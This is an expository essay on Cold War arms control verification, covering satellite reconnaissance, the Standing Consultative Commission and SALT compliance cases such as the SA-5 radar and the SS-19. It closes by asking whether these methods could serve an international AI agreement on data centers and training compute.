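# National technical means as evidence for arms control commissions, and whether an AI commission could have an equivalent

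## What are national technical means, and why did arms control commissions depend on them?

National technical means of verification are the instruments a state uses to observe another from outside its territory and check that it is keeping an agreement. Photographic satellites are the best known, and others include radars and radio receivers. The phrase comes from two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972, at the end of the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited offensive strategic weapons. Neither gave inspectors access to the other side's territory, so each government watched the other with its own equipment. When it saw something doubtful, it could raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission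 (SCC), a joint body that met in private in Geneva.

Researchers who write about AI governance have since adopted the phrase. They ask whether governments could check compliance with an agreement on advanced AI in a similar way, from outside and without the other party's permission. The agreement might be between the United States and China, or among a small group of states.

### The instruments behind the phrase

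Article XII of the ABM Treaty, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, required each party to use the national technical means "at its disposal" in keeping with international law. Each party also promised not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev treat the article as the precedent for openly accepting such observation in a treaty. Yet it lists no instruments. An agreed statement attached to the treaty, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, restricts large phased-array radars but exempts those used to track objects in space or as national technical means. The exemption implies that some radars counted as national technical means, but does not show whether satellites did.

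Satellites nevertheless did most of the monitoring. The historian Dwayne Day describes them in The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. The American CORONA satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, photographed huge areas and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. Their pictures showed buildings, submarines and aircraft, but few technical details. From 1963 a second type, GAMBIT, took close-up photographs of selected targets, which let analysts estimate such things as a missile's range. Radio receivers collected information that photographs could not show. A missile on a test flight radios performance data, called telemetry, to the ground, and the United States picked up these signals from stations around the Soviet border and from ships and aircraft near the end of the flight path.

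By 1968 American analysts trusted the photographs enough to report that the Soviet Union had built no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they believed CORONA would have found any that existed. Verifying a numerical limit depends on this kind of inference. A state can confirm that a ceiling is being kept only if it knows it has seen everything there is to count, which it can't know if its cameras cover only part of the country.

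Planners at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, calculated that in the worst case, monitoring SALT would require launching both GAMBIT and HEXAGON, CORONA's successor, six times a year instead of four. The extra HEXAGON flights, needed mainly to search built-up areas for mobile anti-missile systems twice every six months, would alone cost another $96 million. Day also found signs that officials outside the agency overrated the satellites. One NRO officer wanted the agency's representative in the verification group to "temper the optimism" there.

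At a closed hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal explained to senators why arms control relied on distant instruments instead of inspectors on the ground. Graybeal was the first American commissioner on the SCC and had previously spent fourteen years analyzing foreign missiles for the CIA. He said the Soviet Union regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. In 1964 it rejected an American proposal to freeze the number of strategic delivery vehicles, officially because the proposal required extensive inspection on the ground, though Graybeal suspected that Soviet inferiority in such weapons was another main reason. Around 1966 American planners therefore turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, such as silos, which satellites could monitor more easily.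 The available instruments thus shaped the terms of the agreements as well as providing a way to check compliance. Graybeal judged that better monitoring had made both the 1972 agreements and the later SALT II treaty possible.

### Why the treaties did not explain the phrase

Both governments had flown reconnaissance satellites for more than a decade by 1972, and neither discussed them in public. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, a set of talking notes from shortly before the signing, an interagency committee concluded in May 1969 that satellites were the only feasible way to monitor a strategic arms limit. The committee allowed the American delegation to state in the talks that "national means of verification" included "information-gathering satellites", but forbade it to reveal how effective they were. The notes attribute the vague wording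 to "tacit agreement", but American negotiators did not have to hide from the Soviets what it covered.

*Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, a draft memorandum for Defense Secretary Melvin Laird by Tucker, McLucas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the reasons for secrecy. It advised against any official admission that the satellites existed. An admission could put Soviet leaders under pressure from their own military and security services to respond. Other countries might object to being photographed and campaign to have the practice declared illegal, which would be awkward because the treaty itself tied verification to international law. Once officials had confirmed that the satellites existed, no enforceable rule would stop further details from following, and the Soviets might learn where the cameras were weak. The memorandum also argued that an admission would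 achieve little, since everyone concerned with ratification already knew or assumed that the satellites were there.

Their advice had a mixed reception. Laird came out for limited disclosure on June 8, 1972, and the State Department and the CIA also supported it, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972). On June 17 the White House decided against disclosure. NRO staff guessed that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought disclosure would not help ratification and might provoke a bad reaction abroad.

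In *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* (1972), Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, told the heads of the intelligence agencies that official papers used the phrase *national technical means* "unamplified", with one exception. President Nixon's message sending the agreements to Congress gave interference with a satellite in orbit as an example of what the treaty prohibited. White House staff instructed the military to treat the example as hypothetical. In February 1973, Scientific American's *Reconnaissance and Arms Control* described satellites as the chief means by which both countries checked compliance. The government did not officially acknowledge satellite reconnaissance until 1978, when President Carter wanted to persuade the public that the government could monitor Soviet compliance, according to History News Network's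 *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*.

### Monitoring and verification

Graybeal was careful to distinguish monitoring from verification, though the full phrase "national technical means of verification" combines them. Monitoring means collecting facts, which in the United States was the job of the intelligence agencies. They reported what the Soviets were doing and how well the agencies could observe it. Verification is a judgment about those facts. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that policy officials decided whether an activity was a violation, and then what to do about it, when, and in which forum.

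Satellite images alone cannot establish whether a country is complying with a treaty. An image may show with some confidence that there is a large new hole in the ground, but whether the treaty forbids the hole may depend on the meaning of a word or on what the owner intends to put there. Two governments could in principle agree on what every photograph shows and still disagree about compliance.

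The standard of proof also depends on how much cheating someone thinks would matter. American officials often promised "adequate" verification, and Graybeal advised senators to ask anyone who used the word what they meant by it. Someone who believes a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack can tolerate some gaps in monitoring, because modest cheating would change little. Those who worry that the deterrent is fragile will want to monitor every provision closely. Better cameras do not settle this disagreement, though they may reduce the number of cases in which it matters.

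### The Standing Consultative Commission

During the first session of the talks, in 1969, the delegations considered a suggestion to continue consulting after any agreement, and both sides thought a permanent joint body would probably be useful. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the body was meant to resolve problems that "would inevitably arise". A very similar history that the government gave the Senate three years later, while SALT II was awaiting approval, instead refers to problems that "might possibly arise". The two delegations agreed early on the text that became Article XIII of the ABM Treaty. They formally created the commission in a memorandum of understanding on December 21, 1972, which also made it responsible for a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. The commission first met on May 30, 1973.

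Under Article XIII, the parties would use the commission to consider questions about compliance, to supply information voluntarily when either thought this would build confidence, to discuss any unintended interference with national technical means, and to agree on how and when to destroy or dismantle surplus weapons. They could also discuss changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty and further limits on arms.

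The compliance task covered both breaches and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", words that Graybeal underlined in his written statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said both parts of the mandate had produced exchanges in the commission. The wording suits evidence gathered from a distance, because it let a government ask what an unfamiliar structure was for without alleging a violation. If the treaty had let parties raise only alleged violations, a government would have had to either make an accusation it could not yet prove or stay silent while its suspicion grew. The other side could answer a question without first defending itself against a charge, and because the commission met in private, neither side had to posture for the public.

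The SCC consisted of two national teams. Each had a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as its government wished to send. The US president appointed the American commissioner and deputy. The commissioners met at least twice a year, usually alternating between the Soviet mission in Geneva and an annex of the American one, and either could request an extra session. The eight sessions up to May 1976 lasted between about two and a half and eleven weeks, and the sixteenth was under way by September 1979. Robert Buchheim, then the American commissioner, told senators that compliance questions took up only a small fraction of the time. Most of it was spent on implementation, such as the procedures for dismantling old launchers.

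The commission depended on outside evidence partly because it had no neutral chairman, no inspectors and no instruments of its own. It also could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). A party might volunteer information, but no one could compel it to, so a compliance question had to start with something a government had found out for itself. According to Buchheim, each account in the classified record of American questions began with a finding by US intelligence that something possibly questionable had happened, or might have.

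But the two sides did not depend equally on their instruments. Graybeal pointed out that national technical means matter more to a country watching a closed society than to one watching an open society. Soviet officials had satellites too, but they could also read American newspapers and congressional testimony. In the 1970s, each side's ability to observe the other therefore depended partly on its instruments and partly on how much the other side published.

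Later treaties had similar commissions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had the Special Verification Commission, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, had the Bilateral Consultative Commission. All three treaties also provided for on-site inspections, so the SCC is the clearest case of a commission that had to rely on what each government could see from a distance.

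### The phrase in writing about AI

An agreement on AI would count different things. Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust its internal numbers using a vast quantity of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both training and inference use AI chips, processors designed for these calculations, which operators install in large numbers in data centers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two.

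Data-center capacity and training compute are easy to confuse. Data-center capacity is the electrical power that a site can use, in megawatts (MW). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a particular model, which in 2024 was roughly 10<sup>25</sup> for the most powerful models. A site's capacity gives only an upper bound on the training compute someone could have used there in a given period, because even a large site can spend its time on many small jobs or on running finished models for customers.

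In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) make the fullest attempt among the works discussed here to apply the Cold War vocabulary to these objects. They consider two violations, an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized training run (for example, one above an agreed number of FLOP), and leave the detection of forbidden uses of finished models to later research. They sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation each one needs.

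| Class in Wasil and colleagues | Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Little or none from the suspected state | Remote sensing; whistleblowers; energy monitoring; customs data; financial intelligence |
| Access-dependent | Permission from the suspected state | Inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | Agreement on rules for advanced chips | Tracking the location of chips; automatic reporting by the chips themselves |

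Wasil and colleagues say they borrow the term "national technical means" from the security literature, but they use it much more broadly, to cover any method that a state can use without the approval of the state it suspects. Satellite remote sensing fits the older meaning, but their definition also includes whistleblowers, as well as customs and bank records, which are often held by a third country or a private firm. Even energy monitoring, as they describe it, could rely on power-grid data obtained through espionage.

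For a comparison with the SCC, it is more useful to take the narrower meaning of a state's own instruments observing from outside. The wider class suits a list of everything that might expose a hidden project, but it does not describe well what the Cold War commissions had. In 1972 each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and it is hard to imagine a government making the same promise about informants in its own laboratories. A satellite also returns to the same site month after month, whereas an insider's tip may come only once, and repeating it to the other side may endanger the source. Informants, customs files and bank records may be valuable, but they belong under other kinds of intelligence because they have a different record and different weaknesses.

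The case for modeling an AI commission on the Cold War ones assumes that those commissions worked because each side could observe the other independently. The SCC's structure makes this plausible, since neither party would have had much to ask about without independent evidence. But Buchheim, one of the people who ran the SCC, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that confidentiality had also contributed substantially to its success. An AI commission might manage with weaker means of observation than the SCC had if confidentiality accounted for much of that success. If independent observation was indispensable, however, a commission without it could discuss only what each party chose to disclose.

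## How did an intelligence finding become a question put to the other side?

By 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance issues with the Soviet Union, according to the list Graybeal gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The intelligence finding behind each one passed through several groups of officials in Washington, and the president then had to approve the question. The Defense Department described this procedure in a paper of January 12, 1976, answering a letter from Senator Proxmire. In *SALT Compliance*, White House aide Connor (1976) relayed President Ford's comment that the paper "seems OK to me and may answer responsible critics."

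### From the analysts to the president

Analysts first had to know what to look for. The United States Intelligence Board (USIB), which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work, put a steering group in charge of all monitoring under the new agreements. USIB's *Standing Request for Information* (1972) contains two memoranda from July 28, two months after the signing. In the first, the group's chairman asked the committees that dealt with missiles, photography, intercepted signals and atomic energy to tell him about any Soviet activity that might bear on compliance. The second records a meeting at which the steering group's working group went over instructions for the people who read satellite photographs and discussed a draft report on Soviet forces as of July 1, 1972. The Interim Agreement prohibited new silos for intercontinental missiles after that date, so analysts needed a record of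 what already existed. They knew of about 90 unfinished silos at the signing, and without a record they could later have mistaken one for a breach.

When the analysis suggested a possible compliance problem, the results went to a second working group, on compliance, which the government had set up in early 1973. This group compared the intelligence with the text of the agreements and decided whether there was a compliance question. The Verification Panel, a more senior committee, considered every important case and any minor one the working group could not agree on. Undisputed minor cases could go straight to the National Security Council staff for the president's decision. The panel decided whether its own cases needed discussion in the full council before the president decided. According to the paper that Connor relayed, the president decided "in all cases" whether to raise an issue with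 Moscow. Issues he chose to raise went either to the commission or through ordinary diplomatic channels.

By 1979 some of the names had changed, and a Special Coordination Committee had replaced the Verification Panel, but the steps followed the same order.

The American commissioner therefore had little freedom. He worked from written instructions, which could be very detailed. The National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974) covered procedures for dismantling old launchers, not a suspected breach. In them, Kissinger told the commissioner which terms to press for, which he could drop, and when to ask for new instructions, in two cases after "several weeks" of Soviet refusal. The White House had to clear every substantive statement about the commission's activities.

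These instructions were also late. On April 15, 1974, two members of the council staff warned Kissinger that the session had been running for over two weeks and the American representative still had no instructions. The Soviets were ready to talk about substance, and the staff called the delay "something of an embarrassment". The agencies had been arguing over how much of an obsolete missile site the Soviets should have to destroy, which the staff did not think posed any serious risk to national security. Sending every decision to the president's office keeps the government's position consistent, but it can also leave the commissioner without a position to present.

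Cases went back to the president and his senior advisers after the first exchange with the Soviets. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger (1975) briefed Ford on four issues that the United States had just raised at a special session of the commission. The minutes of the National Security Council (1975) for March 5 list the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the CIA and the arms control agency at the meeting, which lasted less than an hour.

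### Who could stop a question

The working group could end a case early by concluding that the agreements did not cover the activity, or that the evidence had an innocent explanation. If it did not, only the president could formally decide against questioning the other side. The commissioner could not raise a question on his own authority. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that neither he nor the people working with him in the commission made those decisions.

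Senator Edmund Muskie wanted to know whether officials followed any guidelines. The executive branch deleted Buchheim's first answer from the published transcript, but what remains includes several reasons for not asking:

- The question would endanger intelligence sources and methods.
- The matter was trivial and would only annoy everyone concerned.
- Pursuing it would use up more intelligence resources than the subject was worth.
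- It had no direct or indirect connection with the terms of an existing agreement.

Beyond these, Buchheim said, the process was ad hoc and probably should be. He called the reasons common sense, and there is no sign that anyone wrote them down as rules.

A compliance question had to be connected with the treaty, which limited what a government could learn through the commission. An American official who was merely curious about a Soviet building could not use one to find out about it. Buchheim thought that allowing such inquiries "would lead to madness". The Soviets could then have made the same demand about any American building.

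Graybeal also wanted officials to have complete facts before they raised a question, to think several moves ahead, and to look at American programs as well. He warned that a government that rushed to accuse its opponent might hurt itself. But he also thought that delay bred suspicion and might encourage the Soviets to test American resolve, so officials should raise a question as soon as they had their facts straight.

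Senator John Glenn suspected that politics would stop questions from being asked too. The administration was campaigning hard for SALT II, and he doubted that a president who had just won approval for a treaty would want to report a major violation of it. Graybeal disagreed. In his experience, people who believed in arms control had the strongest reason to clear up doubts early, because neglected doubts would grow and undermine the agreement.

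Neither man could prove his point from the public record. Congress received reports of the commission's understandings, and its intelligence committees could see the agencies' monitoring reports. But the witnesses confirmed that Congress did not receive the minutes of the interagency working group, where officials discussed which questions to recommend. Senators could therefore examine the questions the government had asked much more easily than its reasons for dropping the others.

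### The SA-5 radar

Graybeal ranked the case of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, first in importance to American security. Article VI of the ABM Treaty was meant to stop either side from getting around the limits on missile defenses by upgrading its air defenses. It prohibited giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode".

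The treaty did not define that phrase. On April 7, 1972, before the signing, the American delegation had given its own interpretation. A radar would count as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it measured a target vehicle during reentry, when the vehicle comes back down through the atmosphere. The delegation exempted radars used for range safety or for instrumentation, which means measuring how a test is going, and this exemption later caused trouble.

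In 1973, American intelligence several times picked up an unfamiliar radar signal, similar to that of the SA-5 radar, during Soviet ballistic missile tests. In April 1974, analysts connected the signal with the missiles' flights and reentries, which made the matter much more serious. By early 1975, according to the account Connor relayed, they were "reasonably confident" that the radar was an SA-5 and that it was tracking strategic missiles in flight.

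The United States raised the issue in February 1975, near the end of a special session that had begun on January 28. It said that an SA-5 radar "may have been" tracking missiles as they reentered over the test range near Sary Shagan, and asked for clarification at the next regular session. The cautious wording left room for an explanation. Analysts were by then fairly sure about the tracking, but the government still had no proof of its purpose.

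The Soviets answered during the March to May session. They denied having tested any air-defense radar in an ABM mode, including by tracking strategic missiles during reentry. They also pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for instrumentation, and indicated that the SA-5 radar was serving that purpose. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets had cited the American statement of 1972, which contained the exemption they were claiming. He conceded that the statement "may have hurt us".

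By then the activity had apparently stopped, since American instruments had not detected it in any missile test since late February. In late April the American side said it considered the matter closed on this basis and assumed both governments now agreed that using an operational air-defense radar in this way would be inconsistent with the treaty. The Soviets replied that the issue was settled. In the published accounts, they did not admit that the earlier activity had been wrong.

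The purpose of the tracking remained unknown. It could have been instrumentation, as the Soviets said, an attempt to upgrade the SA-5, or a way to collect data for a new system. The Defense Department doubted the Soviet explanation because the Soviet Union had other radars that could do the job without arousing suspicion, and because the tracking stopped when the United States asked about it. The department argued that the tracking could be called a circumvention if it was not a violation.

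The timing is weaker evidence than the department made it out to be. A government with an innocent purpose might also stop tests that were causing a quarrel, especially if it had other radars to use, or the series of tests might have ended anyway. The State Department's report of July 1979, which the Senate committee printed with its hearing, gave a calmer assessment of the danger. It said that even if the Soviets had meant to turn the SA-5 into a missile defense, the tests would have been only a first step. They would also have needed to make extensive changes to other parts of the system, which American intelligence could have observed but had not.

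Graybeal said there were "good and sufficient reasons" for the ten-month delay between April 1974 and February 1975, and that it was legitimate to make sure of the facts first. The executive branch deleted part of his answer. The procedure could move faster. When the Soviets installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula in October 1975, the American commissioner raised it on December 8, between sessions, and had a reply by December 19. A new radar building is easier to identify than the source of an intermittent signal, which may explain part of the difference.

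The two governments later addressed the meaning of the disputed phrase, "tested in an ABM mode", in an agreed statement of the Standing Consultative Commission. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*, both read into the record, give matching explanations. A missile merely passing through the field of view of certain radars would not count as those radars tracking it, and the commission would discuss any ambiguous cases. The SA-5 question helped the two sides identify a gap in the treaty, though it never established what the radar had been doing.

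### A false alarm in 1975

In October and November 1975, an American satellite built to detect missile launches recorded several unexplained events in different parts of the Soviet Union. Analysts considered whether the Soviets were using lasers to interfere with the satellite, which would have breached both 1972 agreements.

Further analysis indicated that the satellite had detected large fires from natural-gas pipelines that had broken in several places. The fires were local and did not reduce the satellite's ability to warn of a missile launch. By January 1976, according to the paper that Connor relayed, the Defense Department considered the initial concern "essentially eliminated", though the agencies kept watching for a repetition. The government never put a question to the Soviets.

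If the United States had asked at once, it would have come close to accusing the Soviet Union of attacking an American satellite, when the cause was burning gas. It would also have revealed to Soviet officials something about what the satellite could detect and what could produce misleading readings. The analysts' check prevented both. But newspapers still reported that the Soviets might be blinding American satellites, and officials had to explain the fires to the press. The public therefore heard about a possible violation that the government had never alleged in Geneva.

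### Asking without revealing the source

A country that asks a compliance question inevitably reveals that it has noticed something. In the SA-5 case, the United States disclosed the type of radar, the part of the flight the radar might have been tracking, and the test range involved. The published accounts do not mention the United States disclosing where or how it had intercepted the signal, which tests it had observed, or how it had matched the signal to the radar. Graybeal cited the case as proof that the commission could handle a sensitive issue without exposing intelligence sources and methods.

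Soviet engineers could work out from the question alone that the United States could recognize an SA-5 signal and connect it with a particular phase of a missile's flight. They would not have learned which receiver had picked up the signal or how many other tests had gone undetected. The United States probably had to reveal the capability to get an answer, but the other details would have been far more useful to anyone planning to hide the next test.

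Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a senior intelligence officer, representing the director of central intelligence, served on the American delegation and advised it on protecting sources. Concern for sources largely determined how officials raised an issue, but Graybeal knew of no case in which it had prevented the United States from "raising, explaining, and defending" its position. He added that if American security were at stake, the government could still show the photographs, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though it had not needed to since.

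Graybeal's assurance deserves some weight, since he had been commissioner until November 1976 and then directed strategic research at the CIA. But he was testifying from memory and had prepared without help from the executive branch. Buchheim had named danger to sources as a reason for not asking at all. Both statements could be true if officials always found a safe way to ask, or if the hard cases never reached Graybeal. He expected the problem to get harder under SALT II, when the governments would have to discuss telemetry.

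Graybeal also believed that secrecy made the agreements stronger. A Soviet planner who did not know how much the Americans could see would have to assume that they might discover any cheating, and Graybeal called this uncertainty one of the best deterrents available. He warned that the Soviets might use the commission to collect intelligence on how the Americans detected things or how often they missed them.

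The argument is reasonable, though no Soviet evidence in the hearing supported it. It also conflicts with Graybeal's own advice to ask early, because every well-founded question makes the other side a little less uncertain about the monitoring. A government that never asks keeps its capabilities secret, but gives the other side no sign that it is watching or that it objects. Graybeal wanted the American public to have confidence in the monitoring, the Soviets to remain unsure about it, and the sources to stay safe. When these aims conflicted, he would put the sources first.

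### What is known of the Soviet procedure

Almost everything published about how Moscow handled these questions comes from Americans. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet commissioner took the questions extremely seriously. For the most sensitive ones, the two commissioners met with only their deputies and executive secretaries present, often at the Soviet commissioner's suggestion, and exchanged formal statements. Graybeal concluded from the replies and from his counterpart's hints that the questions reached the highest level, which he took to mean Brezhnev and the Politburo. Buchheim was convinced that they got there quickly. Howard Stoertz, a senior CIA official, said that a very small circle in the Soviet Union made the decisions on both weapons and negotiations.

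These were informed impressions, and both commissioners said they were not experts on the Soviet Union. American minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) provide more direct evidence, although they record a negotiation over dismantling rather than a compliance question. At 10:30 in the evening on June 18, the Soviet deputy telephoned Graybeal to say that word had just come from Moscow. Half an hour later General Ustinov, the Soviet commissioner, read out his government's wording for a disputed paragraph. Once Graybeal accepted it with small changes, Ustinov said he also had instructions to initial all the documents in time for a summit. They finished at 3:15 in the morning. Ustinov evidently had instructions as tight as Graybeal's.

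It is not known how a Soviet intelligence report became a question to the Americans, but Buchheim noticed a pattern in the results. The Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers of topics, and if their own activities were getting too much attention, they made sure the Americans had something to defend too. Graybeal thought only one of their complaints, about shelters over American missile silos, expressed a real concern. If he was right, the number of questions a government asked in the commission was a poor guide to how much it had found with its instruments.

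### The privacy rule and its critics

Under paragraph 8 of the commission's regulations, the two sides met in private and could publish their proceedings only if both commissioners consented. The senators were unsure what this rule meant, because Graybeal also told them that neither commissioner could veto a decision by the US government. American negotiators had made this clear when they agreed to the rule, and they believed the government could publish the results, or even the proceedings, if it judged that doing so was in the national interest.

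In practice, the two sides told the public little beyond the opening and closing of each session and the date and place of meetings. After a late-night meeting in June 1974, they planned to tell reporters that they had met for one hour on the 18th and two hours on the 19th. They would leave out the time of day so that no one would wonder why the commissioners had been up at three in the morning.

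Leaks themselves became a compliance question. In January 1975 the Soviet commissioner complained that articles in the American press the previous November and December violated the principle of confidentiality. The American side replied that newspaper speculation was different from a statement by officials. It gave him the text of President Ford's remarks at a December 2 press conference to show that the government wanted to stop the speculation. The Soviets raised the matter again in February, then dropped it in April on condition that there were no more leaks. They protested again in March 1978, after the United States published its own paper on SALT compliance.

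Buchheim thought privacy made Soviet officials easier to deal with. They would tolerate almost anything said to them behind closed doors, including talk of cheating, but resented hearing it "out in the street". Graybeal argued that privacy let the two sides clear up a doubtful case before outsiders concluded that the treaty was collapsing.

Confidentiality left the American public with no way to judge the answers. Muskie told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that people were more likely to believe a specific charge that nobody specifically answered than a general assurance that all was well. Laird, by then out of office, had made such charges in *Reader's Digest*. Senator Charles Percy said one issue carrying Laird's accusations had sold 25 million copies. Percy said that because of the confidentiality, senators could only form a judgment themselves and then try to persuade voters that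 they were convinced.

Partial disclosure did not necessarily help. In January 1978 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance about a censored transcript of his testimony on the wider SALT talks. The committee wrote that printing it would add "little, if anything" to public understanding because so much was missing.

In the paper that Connor relayed, the Defense Department had already conceded that its silence might have encouraged rumors and false allegations, and had perhaps been "somewhat self-defeating". The department gave three reasons for having restricted the facts: the risk to ongoing negotiations, the danger to intelligence sources, and the seriousness of accusing another state of breaking a treaty.

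The commission's secrecy also kept out allies. In June 1986 a British peer asked which Soviet breaches of SALT II the government knew about from its own evidence rather than American evidence. According to Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament, the minister replied that Britain was not a party to the agreement and so had no access to the commission's records. She added that Britain had repeatedly urged the Soviet Union to respond to American concerns. Britain was therefore supporting the American questions without being able to read the Soviet answers.

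By then the American government had begun making its accusations in public. In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report alleging seven Soviet violations of arms control agreements. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists noted that the Soviets responded with public complaints about American compliance, but he thought all the disputes could be resolved. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that press allegations of cheating between 1981 and 1985 made it harder for the commission to hold a useful dialogue. The administration also gave the commission a much smaller role in those years, so publicity does not account for all of the commission's difficulties.

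## What did the evidence settle, and what did it fail to settle?

Graybeal gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a list of five questions the Soviet Union had asked, besides the eight American ones. The State Department's July 1979 report adds a sixth Soviet question, about early-warning radars. In nearly every case the government asking had seen something real, but usually either it could not tell what the thing was for or no agreed rule covered it.

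| Asked by | What prompted the question | Reply | Outcome by July 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | SA-5 radar active during missile tests | It was measuring the tests | Activity stopped; purpose unknown |
| US | New silos of an unfamiliar design | They were launch-control posts | US accepted this in early 1977 |
| US | The SS-19, a much larger "light" missile | No rule limited missile size | Moved to the SALT II talks |
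| US | Late dismantling of old launchers | Soviets admitted it | Work completed; date disputed |
| US | More covers over weapons work | No violation and no growing pattern | US saw no further growth |
| US | New missile-defense radar on Kamchatka | The test range already existed | Both sides recognized the range |
| US | Net over a silo at a test range | The rule did not apply | Soviets removed the net |
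| US | Inaccurate report on dismantled test launchers | Not published | US asked for accurate reports |
| USSR | Shelters over Minuteman missile silos | Protection from the weather | US stopped using them |
| USSR | Press stories about the commission | Officials had not written them | No formal complaint after March 1978 |
| USSR | 177 retired Atlas and Titan I launchers | They predated the agreement | SALT II excluded them |
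| USSR | Large radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Warning, space tracking and monitoring | US believed it had removed the concern |
| USSR | One detail in the dismantling of a Montana radar | US showed photographs | Apparently settled |
| USSR | New American early-warning radars | US gave technical data | Soviets "took note" |

Three of the American questions ended after the Soviets stopped an activity or stopped expanding it, and two ended after the governments agreed on new wording. One ended when the Soviets finished overdue work, and another was little more than a request for accurate reporting. The silos were the only case in which American intelligence went on to establish what a suspicious object was for.

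### The launch-control silos

In early 1973, after the Interim Agreement's cutoff date for new launchers, American intelligence found that the Soviets had begun building more silos at their missile bases. If the silos were for missiles, the Soviets had broken the agreement within its first year.

President Nixon raised the matter with Brezhnev in Washington that June, and the two governments exchanged several notes. The Soviets said the silos were control posts for launching missiles housed elsewhere. According to the Defense Department paper that Connor relayed, some people in Washington had already guessed this, but the government could not confirm it. The Soviets built more of the silos near older launch-control facilities through 1974. After an intensive effort, American analysts concluded that the Soviet explanation was probably true.

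Officials then worried that the Soviets might later convert the silos into launchers. If the Soviets built the silos for their whole missile force, they would have about 150. The United States raised this with the commission in early 1975. A year later the question was still open, because analysts had found no feature that ruled out conversion and the Soviets had not agreed to a visible design change that would. The United States closed the discussion in early 1977 on the basis that the silos were in use as control posts.

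The most detailed contemporary criticism of the government's handling of these cases is *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute. Heritage pointed out that the silos reportedly had blow-away doors and suspension equipment like those of missile silos. But it thought it implausible that the Soviets would illegally install 150 missiles, since they could not expect to hide a program that large. After more than three years, the United States knew what the silos were being used for, but it never got a guarantee about their future use and had to rely on continued monitoring.

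### A larger missile and a missing definition

American officials had much less doubt about the facts of the SS-19. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Soviets were replacing the SS-11, a light missile with a volume of 69 cubic meters, with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic meters. But the agreement didn't define a heavy missile, because Soviet negotiators had rejected every numerical definition.

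On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light missile. The Soviets made clear that they disagreed. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets had known how big the SS-19 would be and were unwilling to agree to a statement that made it illegal.

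The agreement did limit the silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. But the Heritage Foundation showed that if both depth and diameter grew by 15 percent, the volume of a roughly cylindrical silo would grow by about 52 percent (1.15<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress that the 15 percent applied to only one dimension or a combination of the two. Even so, a 15 percent increase in diameter alone would add about 32 percent to the volume.

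Graybeal said the silo limit had achieved its purpose of keeping the very large SS-9 out of silos built for the SS-11, and that no one should have expected it to stop the SS-19. Limiting launchers instead of missiles made the agreement easier to verify, but it also let the Soviets put bigger missiles in the launchers.

The United States raised the issue in early 1975, nearly two years after the first SS-19 test in April 1973. Raymond McCrory of the CIA explained that analysts had needed time to determine the missile's volume, and Graybeal added that officials had disagreed about how to approach the problem. The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement limited launchers rather than missiles and that negotiators had settled the matter in 1972.

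In April 1975 both sides left the question to the SALT II negotiators, who eventually defined the boundary between light and heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, the weight of the payload a missile can deliver. They set the boundary at the size of the SS-19, so the missile the United States had complained about became the largest permitted light missile. The United States never ratified the SALT II treaty.

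Senator Glenn feared that the Americans were making the same mistake again. The State Department had given figures for the new limit, 90,000 kilograms at launch and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight, and the Soviets had said nothing. McCrory replied that the figures applied only to America's own new missile. Graybeal warned the senators never to treat silence as agreement.

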